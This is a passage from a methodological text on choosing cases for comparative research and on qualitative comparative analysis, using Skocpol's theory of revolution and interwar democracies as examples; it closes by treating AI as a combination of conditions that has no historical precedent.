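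The support is weaker than that figure suggests, because it comes from one revolution, Bolivia's. That revolution happened 17 years after Bolivia's defeat, so if Geddes had allowed 15 years instead of 20, none of the three revolutions would have counted as following a defeat. If defeat had no effect and the three revolutions fell at random among the 77 periods in the larger count, at least one would still follow a defeat about 28% of the time. The periods are also not fully independent, since Peru and Bolivia lost the same wars in 1839 and 1883.

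Even a real difference in rates would not show that defeat causes revolution because, as Sekhon warns, weak states may be more likely both to be attacked and to have revolutions. Suppose that a weak state has a 20% chance of revolution in any period, whether or not it has lost a war, and that a strong state has none. If 50 of 100 weak states and 10 of 100 strong states are defeated, revolutions follow 10 of the 60 defeats (1 in 6) and occur in 10 of the 140 other cases (1 in 14). Defeat has no effect on revolution in this example, yet the gap is about as large as the one in Latin America. To remove the gap, an analyst would have to compare weak states only with other weak states.

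Skocpol could reject the whole test because all nine countries had been Spanish colonies and, as Munck (1998) explains in *Canons of Research Design in Qualitative Analysis*, she excluded former colonies from her theory. Sekhon agreed with Geddes that it is unclear why the theory should exclude them. A narrow scope protects a theory from counterexamples, but it also leaves few cases that could support it, and a theory that does not extend to Bolivia gives little guidance about more remote cases.

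### What positive cases can show on their own

An analyst can test whether a condition is necessary using only cases where the outcome occurred, because one such case without the condition refutes the claim. The political scientist Douglas Dion read Skocpol as proposing only necessary conditions, and he argued that Mexico in 1910 and Nicaragua in 1979 do not belong among the revolutions in Geddes's table. With those two removed, no revolution in the table occurred without a defeat, so foreign threat could still be necessary.

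Passing this test may mean very little. In Sekhon's example, the star Sirius exists whenever it rains in Boston, but nobody would call it a cause of the rain. If 95% of comparable countries have some irrelevant feature, three that had revolutions will all have it 86% of the time. If only half of them have it, the figure is 12.5%, so a perfect record is stronger evidence. The analyst has to look beyond the positive cases to find out how common the feature is. For this reason, Dion's critic Jason Seawright argued that all four cells of a table like Geddes's are relevant to a claim about necessity.

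Three positive cases are also weak evidence that a condition will be necessary next time. If one revolution in five occurred without the condition, a sample of three revolutions would still show no exception about half the time. A study would need 14 revolutions to bring that chance below 5%.

Munck defends studies of positive cases on other grounds. He cites Lieberson, otherwise a severe critic of comparisons between few cases, who held that researchers need to know why something exists before they ask why it varies. Geddes agreed that such studies are ideal for finding out how an event came about and for suggesting causes, but she denied that they can test the theories they produce.

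Mikkelsen (2017), in *Negative Case Selection*, accepts that researchers can trace a causal process using only positive cases, but argues that they should also check whether the same process operated where the outcome did not occur. For example, Nina Tannenwald attributed America's later restraint with nuclear weapons partly to a moral taboo. She then examined the decision to bomb Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and found that moral arguments had not played the same role. If officials in 1945 had felt the taboo just as strongly and dropped the bombs anyway, that would have counted against her explanation.

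### Which negative cases count

In a study of social revolutions, almost every country in almost every year is a negative case, meaning one where no revolution occurred. *The Possibility Principle* (Mahoney and Goertz, 2004) defends the rule that a negative case counts only if the outcome was possible in it. The rule excludes the United States in 1900, for example, because nobody thinks it could have had a social revolution.

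Counting cases in which the outcome was impossible makes a comparison look more informative than it is. In Sekhon's calculation, adding quiet periods lowered the rate of revolution without defeat from 1 in 18 to 1 in 34. If revolution was impossible in many of those periods, the lower figure exaggerates the effect of defeat.

It is hard to decide where an outcome was possible without assuming the theory being tested. One approach is to include any case with at least one condition that could plausibly promote the outcome. Japan in 1868 qualifies because it was under serious foreign pressure. But an analyst who sees the outcomes before setting the rule can dismiss any inconvenient negative case as impossible, so it is safer to set the rule first and base it on evidence from elsewhere. *Appendix F*, a note on choosing negative cases, finds the principle most useful for theories about combinations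 of conditions that are present or absent, and less useful for probabilistic theories. If causes only change the odds, no clear line separates an impossible revolution from a very unlikely one.

Choosing at random avoids this favoritism, but it works badly with few cases. A random sample of ten from the 77 Latin American periods would contain no revolution about 65% of the time. The political scientists Gary King, Robert Keohane and Sidney Verba, whose rules Munck summarizes, therefore advise researchers with few cases to choose them deliberately so that the suspected cause varies, without regard to the outcome. In their view, the worst error is to pick cases in which the cause and the outcome are already known to vary together as the theory predicts.

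### Matching cases, and what the match leaves out

Researchers who compare a few cases usually use one of two designs. In a *most-similar design*, the cases are alike in many ways but have different outcomes. Jeffery Paige, for instance, called Central America a "fortuitous natural experiment" because its countries ended up with such different regimes. In a *most-different design*, the cases have little in common except the outcome. The first design corresponds to Mill's method of difference and the second to his method of agreement, but the labels are confusing, and Sekhon pairs them the other way around.

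A most-different design contains only positive cases, so at best it tests whether a condition is necessary. A most-similar design also includes a negative case, but the analyst matches the cases only on the conditions they thought to compare.

Two cases that match on every listed condition can still differ in the order of events. Sewell describes how the French National Assembly at first saw the storming of the Bastille in July 1789 as a disaster. Then the king withdrew his troops, and the deputies began to speak of the attack as a legitimate rising of the people. If the king had withdrawn the troops before the attack, the deputies would have had much less reason to excuse the violence. A table that recorded only whether each event happened would be identical for both sequences.

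Pace can matter in the same way. The political scientist Mark Beissinger argued that protests in the Soviet Union between 1987 and 1990 came so quickly that each encouraged the next, while officials were too confused and divided to respond. If the same protests had been spread over 30 years, they might not have brought down the state.

An analyst who suspects that the order or speed of events affected the outcome can add it as a condition, such as "the treasury ran out of money before the peasants revolted". This requires a theory about which sequences matter, because even four events can occur in 24 different orders. Like any added condition, it also requires more cases.

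### How scholars of revolution choose their cases

Published research follows little of this advice. Beck examined all 148 comparative studies of revolution found in a search of English-language books and articles from 1970 to 2009. Only 65 explained how the cases were chosen, and the share that did so fell from about half in the 1970s to less than 40% in the 2000s.

Among those 65 studies, about three-quarters cited some similarity between the cases, such as their type, period or region, as a reason for choosing them. Nearly a third gave practical reasons. One author compared Vietnam with West Africa because they were regions "which I know something about". Only nine studies cited the use of negative or counterfactual cases, though more may have used them, since Beck counted only the reasons authors gave. Random sampling was rarer still, although Diana Russell drew cases at random from a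 list of 28 rebellions.

Researchers also kept returning to the same events. Twelve revolutions and uprisings made up 39% of all the cases studied, and 191 others made up the rest. Nicaragua's 1979 revolution appeared in 39 studies, more than any other, while France's appeared in 24 and Iran's, also in 1979, appeared in 23. Beck could find no difference in historical or geopolitical importance that explained why Nicaragua's revolution was studied more than Iran's. When several studies of revolution agree, it is therefore worth checking how many examined the same countries.

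## Qualitative comparative analysis

Charles Ragin introduced qualitative comparative analysis (QCA) in *The Comparative Method* (1987). The method lets researchers compare more cases than they can keep in their heads, without assuming that an outcome has a single cause or that causes act separately. The analyst records which conditions each case has, groups the cases that share a combination, and uses a simple algebra to find the combinations that occur with the outcome. Rubinson and Ragin's *Qualitative Comparative Analysis for Qualitative Field Research* (2025) considers the method ideal for 10 to 50 cases and mentions a bibliography of almost 2,500 publications on QCA and related methods.

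### From cases to a truth table

The analyst starts with an outcome and a set of cases in which it was possible, then chooses a few conditions that theory or earlier research suggests. Benoît Rihoux and Gisèle De Meur, for example, compared European countries where democracy survived the interwar years with others where it collapsed. TASO's *Qualitative Comparative Analysis*, a briefing from a British center for research on higher education, reproduces one of their tables, which has four conditions: high national income per head (R, for rich), a large urban population (U), high literacy (L) and a large industrial workforce (F, for factories).

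The analyst codes each condition as present or absent and puts countries with the same four answers together. This produces a *truth table*, which has one row for each possible combination of conditions. Four conditions make 16 rows, but the 18 countries fill only these six:

| Countries | R | U | L | F | Democracies that survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium, Netherlands, United Kingdom, Germany | yes | yes | yes | yes | 3 of 4 |
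| Sweden, France, Austria | yes | no | yes | yes | 2 of 3 |
| Ireland | yes | no | yes | no | 1 of 1 |
| Czechoslovakia | no | yes | yes | yes | 1 of 1 |
| Finland, Hungary, Poland, Estonia | no | no | yes | no | 1 of 4 |
| Italy, Romania, Portugal, Spain, Greece | no | no | no | no | 0 of 5 |

The next step is to label each row as positive or negative. Three rows, containing 11 of the 18 countries, are contradictory because they include both survivors and failures. Rubinson and Ragin advise going back to the cases. A contradiction may arise because somebody miscoded a country, the analyst left out a condition, or the combination usually but not always leads to the outcome.

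Analysts can easily remove contradictions for bad reasons. If the analyst lowered the income cutoff until Finland counted as rich, Finland would join Ireland and its old row would contain only failures. But if the only reason for moving the cutoff is that Finland's democracy survived, the new table is no evidence that income matters. TASO calls adding a condition a simple solution, but even a random condition would often work. Suppose the analyst tosses a coin for each country and adds the result as a fifth condition. There is a 7 in 8 chance that at least one of Belgium, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom gets a different result from Germany, and any that do will form a row in which every democracy survived.

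The analyst can instead accept a contradictory row if its *consistency*, the share of its cases that have the outcome, is high enough. Rubinson and Ragin recommend a minimum of 0.80 for countries and other large units and 0.75 for individuals, with stricter minimums for many small studies.

### Simplifying the table

In QCA notation, a capital letter means that a condition is present and a small letter that it is absent. Letters written together mean "and", and a plus sign means "or". If the outcome occurs in both ABC and ABc, then it occurs with A and B whether or not C is present, so the analyst can drop C:

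ABC + ABc = AB

Mill's method of difference uses two cases with different outcomes to show that a condition matters, whereas here the analyst uses two rows with the same outcome to show that C does not matter when A and B are both present. C could still matter in other combinations. A computer program compares rows in this way until it can drop no more conditions, and then removes any combination that the others already cover.

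For the interwar democracies, the result depends on the minimum consistency:

| Minimum consistency | Positive rows | Simplified formula | Survivors covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | Ireland; Czechoslovakia | RuLf + rULF | 2 of 8 |
| 0.75 | the same, and Belgium's row | RuLf + ULF | 5 of 8 |
| 0.65 | the same, and Sweden's row | RuL + ULF | 7 of 8 |

With the cutoff at 0.75, Belgium's row and Czechoslovakia's both count as positive. They differ only in income, so income drops out of the formula, leaving ULF (cities, literacy and industry). With the cutoff at 0.80, Belgium's row no longer counts as positive, and low income stays in the formula as if it had helped Czechoslovakia.

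The formulas allow for plurality of causes, because each combination of conditions is a separate route to the outcome. They also allow for interaction, because the conditions in a combination need to occur together. Each condition is therefore a candidate INUS condition.

Qualitative comparative analysis can reveal causes that do not show up in averages. Suppose an outcome occurs when A and B are both present, or when C is present and B is absent (AB + bC). Across the eight combinations of A, B and C, it occurs in two of the four with B and two of the four without it, so B seems to make no difference. But B produces the outcome when A is present and C is absent, and prevents it when C is present and A is absent.

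The analyst also tests for necessary conditions and separately analyzes the cases without the outcome. All eight surviving democracies were in countries with high literacy, so literacy could be necessary, but it was not sufficient, since five other literate countries lost their democracies. For the collapses, a minimum consistency of 0.75 gives the formula ruf, which means low income, few cities and little industry. This covers eight of the ten failures but not Germany or Austria, which neither analysis explains.

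QCA therefore avoids two of the assumptions that Lieberson objected to, that an outcome has a single cause and that causes do not interact. It still depends on correct coding and a complete list of candidate causes. In *Qualitative Comparative Analysis vis-à-vis Regression*, Seawright (2005) argued that QCA's assumptions about causation are at least as restrictive as those of regression, the standard statistical technique it was supposed to improve on.

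### Degrees of membership

Many conditions are matters of degree, so Ragin later extended QCA to *fuzzy sets*, in which a case can belong to a category to any degree from 0 to 1. Choosing these scores is called *calibration*. In Rubinson and Ragin's example of elderly people, a researcher might give everyone over 79 a score of 1, everyone under 60 a score of 0, and people in between intermediate scores. A score of 0.5 is the crossover point, where a person is as much in the category as out of it. Age differences above 79 or below 60 don't affect the score, so people of 85 and 95 both score 1.

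A case's membership in a combination of conditions is its lowest score on any of them, and its membership in a set of alternative conditions is its highest. The analyst subtracts a case's score on a condition from 1 to get its score for the absence of that condition.

If a condition X is sufficient for an outcome Y, no case should belong to X more than it belongs to Y. Two measures show how closely the cases follow this pattern:

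consistency = sum of min(X, Y) / sum of X

coverage = sum of min(X, Y) / sum of Y

Here min(X, Y) is the smaller of a case's two scores.

| Case | X | Y | min(X, Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Total | 2.5 | 2.7 | 2.4 |

Consistency is 2.4/2.5, or 0.96. It is below 1 only because X is greater than Y in case 2. Coverage is 2.4/2.7, or about 0.89, so X accounts for most of the outcome. The same 0.89 is also the consistency of the claim that X is *necessary* for Y, and it is just below the minimum of 0.9 that Rubinson and Ragin require for necessity.

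Consistency can be high even when coverage is low. Rubinson and Ragin studied 39 women whom American authorities had sent back to Mexico for crossing the border without permission. Women with little education, no job, strong ties to the United States and much experience of crossing intended to cross again, with a consistency of 0.99. But coverage was 0.27, because only six of the women clearly fitted the description.

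The analyst builds the truth table from fuzzy scores by assigning each case to the one row in which its membership is above 0.5. Rutten (2025), in *Making degreeness count in QCA*, points out that fuzziness therefore plays no role in simplifying the table, only in calculating how well conditions and outcomes fit.

Rutten objects that fuzzy scores let every case count as evidence that a condition is sufficient, whereas yes-or-no coding counts only the cases that have the condition. Suppose one country scores 0.9 on a condition and 0.1 on the outcome, and twenty others score 0.2 on the condition and 0.3 on the outcome. Only the first country really has the condition, and it lacks the outcome, so yes-or-no coding gives a consistency of 0. The fuzzy formula gives (0.1 + 4)/(0.9 + 4), or 0.84, which is above the usual minimum. Rutten suggests expressing degree in words instead of scores.

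Changing to fuzzy scores can also lower consistency. Rohlfing (2020) shows that the direction of the effect is unpredictable because the formula gives cases different weights. In the table of four cases, X has a fuzzy consistency of 0.96. With yes-or-no coding, its consistency would be 1 if case 2 counted as having the outcome and 0.67 if it did not.

### A fuzzy-set test of Skocpol's theory

Goertz and Mahoney (2004), in *Two-Level Theories and Fuzzy Sets*, used fuzzy sets to test Skocpol's theory of social revolutions. They argued that her critics had misread the theory's two-level structure. At the basic level, state breakdown and peasant revolt are each necessary for a social revolution and together sufficient. The secondary level consists of the causes of breakdown and revolt. Any one of foreign pressure, a powerful landed class or backward agriculture is enough to break a state down,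 and either independent peasant communities or vulnerable landlords are enough to lead to a peasant revolt.

Goertz and Mahoney scored eight cases on the five secondary causes in steps of 0.25. A case's score for state breakdown is the highest of its scores for the three causes of breakdown, and its score for peasant revolt is likewise the highest of its scores for the causes of revolt. They scored social revolution from its three defining parts, which are revolts from below, a transformed state and a transformed class structure. The strict score is the lowest of the scores for these parts, and the lenient score is their average.

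| Case | State breakdown | Peasant revolt | Both | Revolution (strict) | Revolution (lenient) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, 1917 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| France | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| China | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Russia, 1905 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Prussia | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Germany | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.17 |
| England | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.42 |
| Japan | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.42 |

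If scores above 0.5 count as "yes" and the rest as "no", the theory is right about all eight cases. The fuzzy scores are a harder test, although Goertz and Mahoney allowed each case to miss by 0.25 because their scores were approximate. With the strict score, Russia in 1905 and Prussia had more of both causes than the theory allows without a revolution, so the causes do not look sufficient. With the lenient score, these two cases pass, but England and Japan came partway to a revolution with no peasant revolt, so peasant revolt no longer looks necessary. By the usual formula, the consistency of the two causes together is 0.69 with the strict score and 0.88 with the lenient one.

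Goertz and Mahoney concluded that the data substantially support Skocpol. They also used the two-level structure to answer Burawoy and Geddes. Foreign pressure need not be present in every breakdown, because another cause can take its place. For the same reason, they thought a weak correlation between foreign pressure and revolution was hardly any evidence against the theory.

One weakness of this defense is that Goertz and Mahoney calculated state breakdown from its supposed causes instead of checking whether it had happened. Japan and Prussia score 0.75 for breakdown because they were under heavy foreign pressure, even though Skocpol had used them as examples of states that reformed before they could collapse. If Goertz and Mahoney had scored breakdown directly, both cases would have counted against the claim that foreign pressure is enough to cause it. They also based the scores on Skocpol's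 own descriptions, so the test measures whether her book is consistent more than whether it matches the history.

### Tests on data with known causes

Nobody knows for certain what causes revolutions, so researchers cannot use real cases to measure how often QCA is right. Critics have therefore tested it on data they created themselves, with known causes. In *Qualitative Comparative Analysis in Critical Perspective*, Lucas and Szatrowski (2014) simulated several such data sets and found that only 3 of 70 QCA solutions gave the correct causal explanation. They recommended that researchers reject the method.

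Their article drew several replies. Wendy Olsen wrote in *Comment* that they had misunderstood what QCA means by necessary and sufficient causes. Rohlfing refers to a "notorious mistake" in their first simulation. Michael Baumgartner and Alrik Thiem objected to the standard of success. If the true causes are AB + C, a result that includes only C is incomplete but not false. The figure of 3 in 70 is hard to interpret if it counts incomplete answers as failures.

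In *The Double Bind of Qualitative Comparative Analysis*, Arel-Bundock (2022) ran new simulations that took this objection into account. Each data set had 20 to 300 cases and followed a known rule, except for up to three "bad" cases that broke it. Arel-Bundock counted a claim as false only if it contradicted the rule, and judged the software by its best solution when it offered several.

| Data | Minimum consistency | Causal claims that were false |
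|---|---|---|
| 300 cases, one bad | 1.00 | about 38% |
| 300 cases, three bad | 1.00 | more than 70% |
| 20 good cases and one bad | 0.75 | about 30% |
| 20 good cases and three bad | 0.75 | about 60% |
| 50 cases, one bad | 0.75 | about 20% |

One wrongly recorded case can distort the result so much because it can change the label of a whole row. Suppose the true cause is AB, and the records give the wrong outcome for one of fifty ABC cases. If the analyst requires perfect consistency, the ABC row no longer counts as positive. Only ABc is left, so the absence of C appears to be part of the cause.

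A lower minimum helps in large data sets, where a row can contain an error and still meet the minimum. But errors are also harder to avoid in large data sets, which is the double bind of the title. When some combinations were more common than others, as they usually are, researchers typically needed more than 300 cases to find the complete rule. Half of the 199 published studies that Arel-Bundock checked had fewer than 63 cases.

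In a 2015 blog post, *Surprised, anyone?*, Rohlfing had replied to earlier results of this kind that measurement error affects every method. That is true, but a single error does more harm in some methods than in others. Simon Hug had already warned in his 2013 article, *Qualitative Comparative Analysis*, that many researchers use QCA to explore their data and overlook possible errors. Arel-Bundock advises researchers to rely on close knowledge of the cases, which can reveal errors that the software cannot detect.

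In *Fuzzy Sets on Shaky Ground* (2015), Chris Krogslund, Danny Choi and Mathias Poertner reanalyzed three published studies with thousands of different settings to test how much the results depend on the analyst's choices. One study explained the growth of South Korea's welfare state with three conditions, and different settings produced nine different formulas. Another examined why some of 61 Latin American governments opened their economies to trade so quickly. Raising the minimum consistency from 0.75 to 0.77 added weak economic growth to the conditions in its main result.

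They also added a condition made of random numbers to each study. The random condition was part of a supposed cause in 75% of the results for South Korea, 99% for Latin America and 100% for a study of 15 European Union members.

For example, in the interwar table, Ireland is the only country in its row. If the analyst adds a coin toss as a condition and Ireland gets heads, heads becomes part of Ireland's route. To drop it, the analyst needs a country just like Ireland except that it got tails, and there is none. Using fewer conditions makes this less likely because more cases share each row.

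These tests exaggerate the problem in one way. Krogslund and colleagues drew the minimum consistency at random from the whole range between 0 and 1, and no careful researcher would choose 0.2. With settings above 0.5, moving the crossover point by up to 5% also hardly changed the Latin American results. But a researcher could easily have chosen 0.77 instead of 0.75. Krogslund and colleagues proposed that researchers publish the results for all settings before arguing for one of them, not that they give up QCA.

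Bear Braumoeller's *Guarding Against False Positives in Qualitative Comparative Analysis* (2015) presents a test of how often a QCA result would arise by chance. The test shuffles the outcomes among the cases many times (10,000 by default in the software version, *fsQCApermTest*) and counts how often a combination fits as well as it did in the real data. It also corrects for the number of combinations the analyst tried. Braumoeller applied it to a study of which protest movements succeeded in the Arab Spring and found that even very strong QCA results could plausibly be due to chance. Gibson and Vann (2016), in *The Bootstrapped Robustness Assessment for Qualitative Comparative Analysis*, developed a related check based on whether QCA finds a pattern in random data.

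Ireland's row has perfect consistency, but if we randomly shuffled the eight survivals among the 18 countries, Ireland would get one 44% of the time. A row of four survivors and no failures would occur by chance about 2% of the time, which is still too often to pass at the usual 5% level after correcting for the six rows tested. A row of five survivors and no failures would pass, at 0.7%, but no row in the table has five survivors.

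Rubinson and Ragin's account of QCA contains a possible answer. They call it a descriptive technique that does not draw conclusions about a wider population and cannot establish causation. On this view, researchers use it to find patterns and then study individual cases to learn what caused those patterns. A pattern in 18 countries is a fact about those countries, whether or not it arose by chance. Albayrak, writing in 2026, claims more for QCA, presenting it as a way to explain how combinations of conditions produce outcomes, which Mill's methods cannot do well enough.

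Rubinson and Ragin's position is easier to defend, but it limits what researchers can do with the results. Suppose a researcher codes twenty past technologies and finds a formula for the ones that governments restricted. The formula would summarize those twenty. To apply it to AI, the researcher would also need evidence from within the cases that the conditions in the formula caused the restrictions.

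### Coincidence analysis

Baumgartner developed an alternative called coincidence analysis. QCA starts with complete rows and removes conditions from them, whereas coincidence analysis starts with single conditions and adds others only when necessary. It tests whether each condition is sufficient by itself, then tests pairs and larger combinations, skipping any that contain a condition or combination already found sufficient. It then joins the sufficient combinations with "or" until they cover enough of the outcome, leaving out any that are not needed. Barry Cooper and Judith Glaesser (2016) compare the two ways of reducing a truth table.

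Coincidence analysis can also treat several factors as possible outcomes, so the analyst doesn't have to choose one in advance. It can look for chains, in which A causes B and B causes C, or for a common cause of two outcomes.

For the interwar democracies, with minimums of 0.75 for both consistency and coverage, this procedure gives two answers. One is that democracy survived in rich countries, and the other is that it survived in industrial countries. Both are much simpler than RuLf + ULF, QCA's formula at the same minimum consistency. That formula includes Ireland's lack of cities only because no country with a large urban population matched Ireland in every other way. The simpler answers go further beyond the evidence because they also apply to combinations that none of the 18 countries had, such as wealth with low literacy.

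QCA can also produce several solutions that fit the data equally well. In Arel-Bundock's simulations, the software gave a single solution 77% of the time, but for one data set it gave 72 different solutions. A researcher who publishes only one of them gives readers a false impression of certainty.

In the interwar data, eight countries were rich and eight were industrial, and democracy survived in six countries of each group. The groups differ only in that Ireland was rich but not industrial, while Czechoslovakia was industrial but not rich. Democracy survived in both countries, so the comparison gives no reason to prefer wealth to industry as the explanation.

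## Combinations of conditions that history never produced

The 18 countries in the interwar study fill only six of the 16 rows in its truth table. None of the countries had both large cities and low literacy, for example, so the comparison cannot show whether democracy would have survived in such a country. Schneider and Wagemann (2012), in *Limited diversity and logical remainders*, define a *logical remainder* as a row with too little evidence to test whether its combination is sufficient for the outcome. *Limited diversity* means that many more combinations are possible than are observed.

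Nearly every comparison of precedents has this problem, because each additional yes-or-no condition doubles the number of rows. Five conditions give 32 rows, and eight, as in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, give 256. Seven cases fill at most seven rows, so at least 25 of the 32 rows, or 249 of the 256, are empty.

A target case is therefore unlikely to have an exact precedent. Suppose each condition is present half the time, independently of the others. With five conditions, the chance that at least one of seven precedents has the same combination as the target is 1 − (31/32)⁷, or about 20%. With eight conditions, it is under 3%. If there are five conditions, an analyst would need 22 precedents for an even chance of a match. If there are eight, the analyst would need 178.

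The coding of a single case can also leave a row without any cases. In Albayrak's simplified table of Skocpol's cases, England had no state breakdown. Every state breakdown in that table is accompanied by a peasant uprising and followed by a social revolution, so a reader could conclude that breakdown is enough by itself to cause one. In Skocpol's own account, England belongs in the empty row because its state broke down without a peasant uprising.

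### Why rows are empty

Glaesser (2022) explains in *Limited diversity and QCA solution types* that rows can be empty for different reasons. Sometimes the sample is too small, and more cases would fill the gap.

In other studies, one condition helps to cause another. Ragin and Sonnett (2004), in *Between Complexity and Parsimony*, invented 19 countries to illustrate the causes of generous welfare states. Six have both strong unions and strong left parties, eight have only strong unions, five have neither, and none has only a strong left party. Glaesser suggests that unions may have come first and made strong left parties possible, in which case studying more countries would not turn up the missing combination.

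Some combinations are impossible. If vocational training is open only to people with a school qualification, nobody can have a vocational qualification without a school qualification. An analyst doesn't need a prediction for an impossible combination, since no target case can have it.

Even a large sample can leave rows empty. Ragin and Sonnett mention data on 758 people that filled only 24 of 32 rows, with 97% of the people in just 13 of them. If each person had been equally likely to fall in any row, every row would almost certainly have been filled. But social conditions such as income, education and occupational prestige cluster, so a target case with an unusual mix of features is even less likely to have a precedent than the calculation above suggests.

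### Three ways to treat an empty row

Qualitative comparative analysis can produce three formulas from the same table, depending on what the analyst assumes about the empty rows. Each assumption is a *counterfactual*, a claim about what would have happened in a case that never existed.

Ragin and Sonnett use Olav Schram Stokke's study of ten attempts to shame countries that had violated international fishing agreements. Five attempts succeeded. Stokke recorded whether the critics could cite the agreement's scientific advisers (A), whether the country had broken an explicit commitment (C), whether it needed future deals under the agreement (S, for "shadow of the future"), whether changing its behavior would be inconvenient (I), and whether defiance would hurt its government politically at home (R, for "reverberation"). The ten attempts cover eight of the 32 possible combinations of these conditions.

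| Solution | Formula for success | Empty rows treated as successes |
|---|---|---|
| Complex | ASIR + ACSir + Acsir | 0 of 24 |
| Intermediate | Ai + ASR | 6 of 24 |
| Parsimonious | i + SR | 16 of 24 |

For the *complex*, or conservative, solution, the program simplifies using only the rows that contain cases. Glaesser points out that anyone who reads the resulting formula as a full list of the ways to succeed is still assuming that none of the empty rows would have had the outcome.

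For the *parsimonious solution*, the program treats an empty row as a success whenever that makes the formula shorter. The resulting formula is that shaming works if compliance is convenient, or if the country needs future deals and would suffer politically at home. It no longer includes scientific advice, although every successful attempt had it.

For the *intermediate solution*, the analyst fills a row only if existing knowledge supports the assumed outcome. Ragin and Sonnett call a counterfactual "easy" if it adds a helpful condition to a combination that already succeeded. One combination, Acsir, succeeded without political cost at home, so it is easy to assume it would also have succeeded with one. A "difficult" counterfactual removes a condition that probably helped. Dropping scientific advice (A) from the formula requires assuming that shaming would have worked without it, so the intermediate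 solution keeps A.

### The dispute over which solution to trust

Ragin and Sonnett prefer the intermediate solution, which they think comes closest to what a historian who knew the cases would conclude. Schneider and Wagemann (2013), in *Doing Justice to Logical Remainders in QCA*, agree that researchers should use theory to fill empty rows, but they warn that the standard procedure can still allow untenable assumptions. They propose stricter rules. For example, a researcher who claims that scientific advice is necessary may not also assume that shaming would have succeeded without it. They also suggest including well-supported counterfactuals that do not shorten the formula.

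Glaesser objects that these rules can be circular. A condition may look necessary only because the rows without it contain no cases, and the analyst then uses its supposed necessity to decide what would have happened in those rows. In Stokke's table, only one of the eight observed combinations lacks scientific advice, so there is little evidence that advice is necessary.

The philosopher Michael Baumgartner, in *Parsimony and Causality*, argues that only the parsimonious solution can be interpreted causally. Suppose high national income, strong left parties and a small foreign population are together sufficient for a high level of education. Those three conditions plus a blond prime minister are then also sufficient, but the prime minister's hair color is not a cause of the high level of education. By Mackie's definition, a cause must be a needed part of a sufficient combination. A complex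 solution may contain conditions that are not needed, because the rows that would let the program drop them are empty.

Baumgartner tested this with an imaginary world in which education (E) has exactly two causes, a large native population (A) and high national income (D). A large native population also produces strong left parties (C), and so do strong unions (B). Only eight of the 16 combinations of A, B, C and D can occur in this world, and Baumgartner gave the program all eight. The complex solution, AC + BCD + abcD, wrongly included unions and left parties. The parsimonious solution, A + D, was correct.

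To reach it, however, the program had to treat six empty rows as if they had the outcome, and at least five were impossible in that world. For instance, a large native population could never occur without strong left parties. Schneider and Wagemann want to forbid this kind of assumption. Baumgartner blames the algorithm and recommends coincidence analysis, which finds the same causes without making assumptions about empty rows.

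The two sides are partly answering different questions. In *Qualitative Comparative Analysis and robust sufficiency*, Baumgartner (2021) explains that some researchers want combinations that reliably bring about the outcome, and don't mind if these include irrelevant conditions. Others, including Baumgartner, want only true causes, and accept that these may not be enough to produce the outcome. He reports that parsimonious solutions contain no false causes when the data have gaps but no errors, a result he and Alrik Thiem established in *Often Trusted But Never (Properly) Tested*.

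Glaesser's experiment shows how much the question matters. She studied which of 149 Germans who had attended a Hauptschule, the most basic kind of secondary school, went on to earn a higher qualification. Her four conditions were sex, social class, parents' education, and whether the primary school had recommended a more advanced school. Each of the 16 possible combinations had its own row in her table, and every row contained people. From the full table, she found that pupils earned a higher qualification if they had the higher recommendation and an educated parent, and were either female or from a higher social class.

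Glaesser then reran the analysis, treating the nine rows with fewer than ten people as empty. She knew the outcomes in those rows, so we can check what each solution implies about them. Only one of the nine had met her minimum consistency of 0.80.

| Solution from the reduced table | Hidden rows predicted to have the outcome | Hidden rows predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Complex | 0 | 8 of 9 |
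| Intermediate | 1 | 9 of 9 |
| Parsimonious | 8 | 2 of 9 |

The parsimonious solution predicted outcomes in the hidden rows badly. It implied that a higher social class was enough by itself, but only 15 of the 31 people from that class in those rows had moved up. It did well as a list of causes, because every condition in it also appears in the solution from the full table. The complex solution made only one wrong prediction, but it included *lower* social class in its explanation of girls' success. Each hidden row contained one to nine people, so different outcomes for a few of them could have changed these scores.

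The intermediate solution was right about everything because Glaesser's assumptions were right. When she tried less plausible assumptions, she got different formulas, and she could not have known from the reduced table which to believe.

### A target case in an empty row

In a smaller example, someone knows of four precedents, and the target case has a combination of conditions that none of them had.

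| Case | A | B | C | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| ABc | yes | yes | no | yes |
| aBc | no | yes | no | no |
| abc | no | no | no | no |
| Target: AbC | yes | no | yes | ? |

The two positive precedents differ only in C, so the complex solution is AB. The parsimonious solution is A, because no negative precedent has A. Only the parsimonious solution predicts the outcome for the target.

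The precedents show that A matters, since ABc and aBc are a matched pair. But A never occurred without B, so they don't show whether A works without B. Four of the eight possible rows have no precedent, and the outcome could be present or absent in each, so 2⁴, or 16, rules fit the precedents. The target has the outcome under eight of these rules and lacks it under the other eight.

The intermediate solution depends on what the analyst believes about B. If B generally helps to produce the outcome, removing it is a difficult counterfactual, and the solution remains AB. If B generally hinders the outcome, removing it is an easy counterfactual, and the solution becomes A.

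A standard statistical model assumes that effects add up, so it would predict the outcome for the target, AbC. The outcome is absent in aBc and present in ABc, so the model gives A an effect of 1. The outcome is the same in abc and aBc, and the same in ABc and ABC, so B and C each get an effect of 0. The model therefore predicts 1 for AbC. Ragin and Sonnett complain that such models hide the problem of empty rows, since the assumption that fills them is built into the method.

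Baumgartner's defense of parsimony does not support the prediction either. In his view, the solution A means that A is a cause of the outcome, which can be true even if A produces the outcome only in combination with B.

### AI as an unobserved combination

Most of the features that people cite when they call AI unprecedented have precedents, but no single precedent has all of them. For example, chemistry has both civilian and military uses, and private companies have led the development of many technologies.

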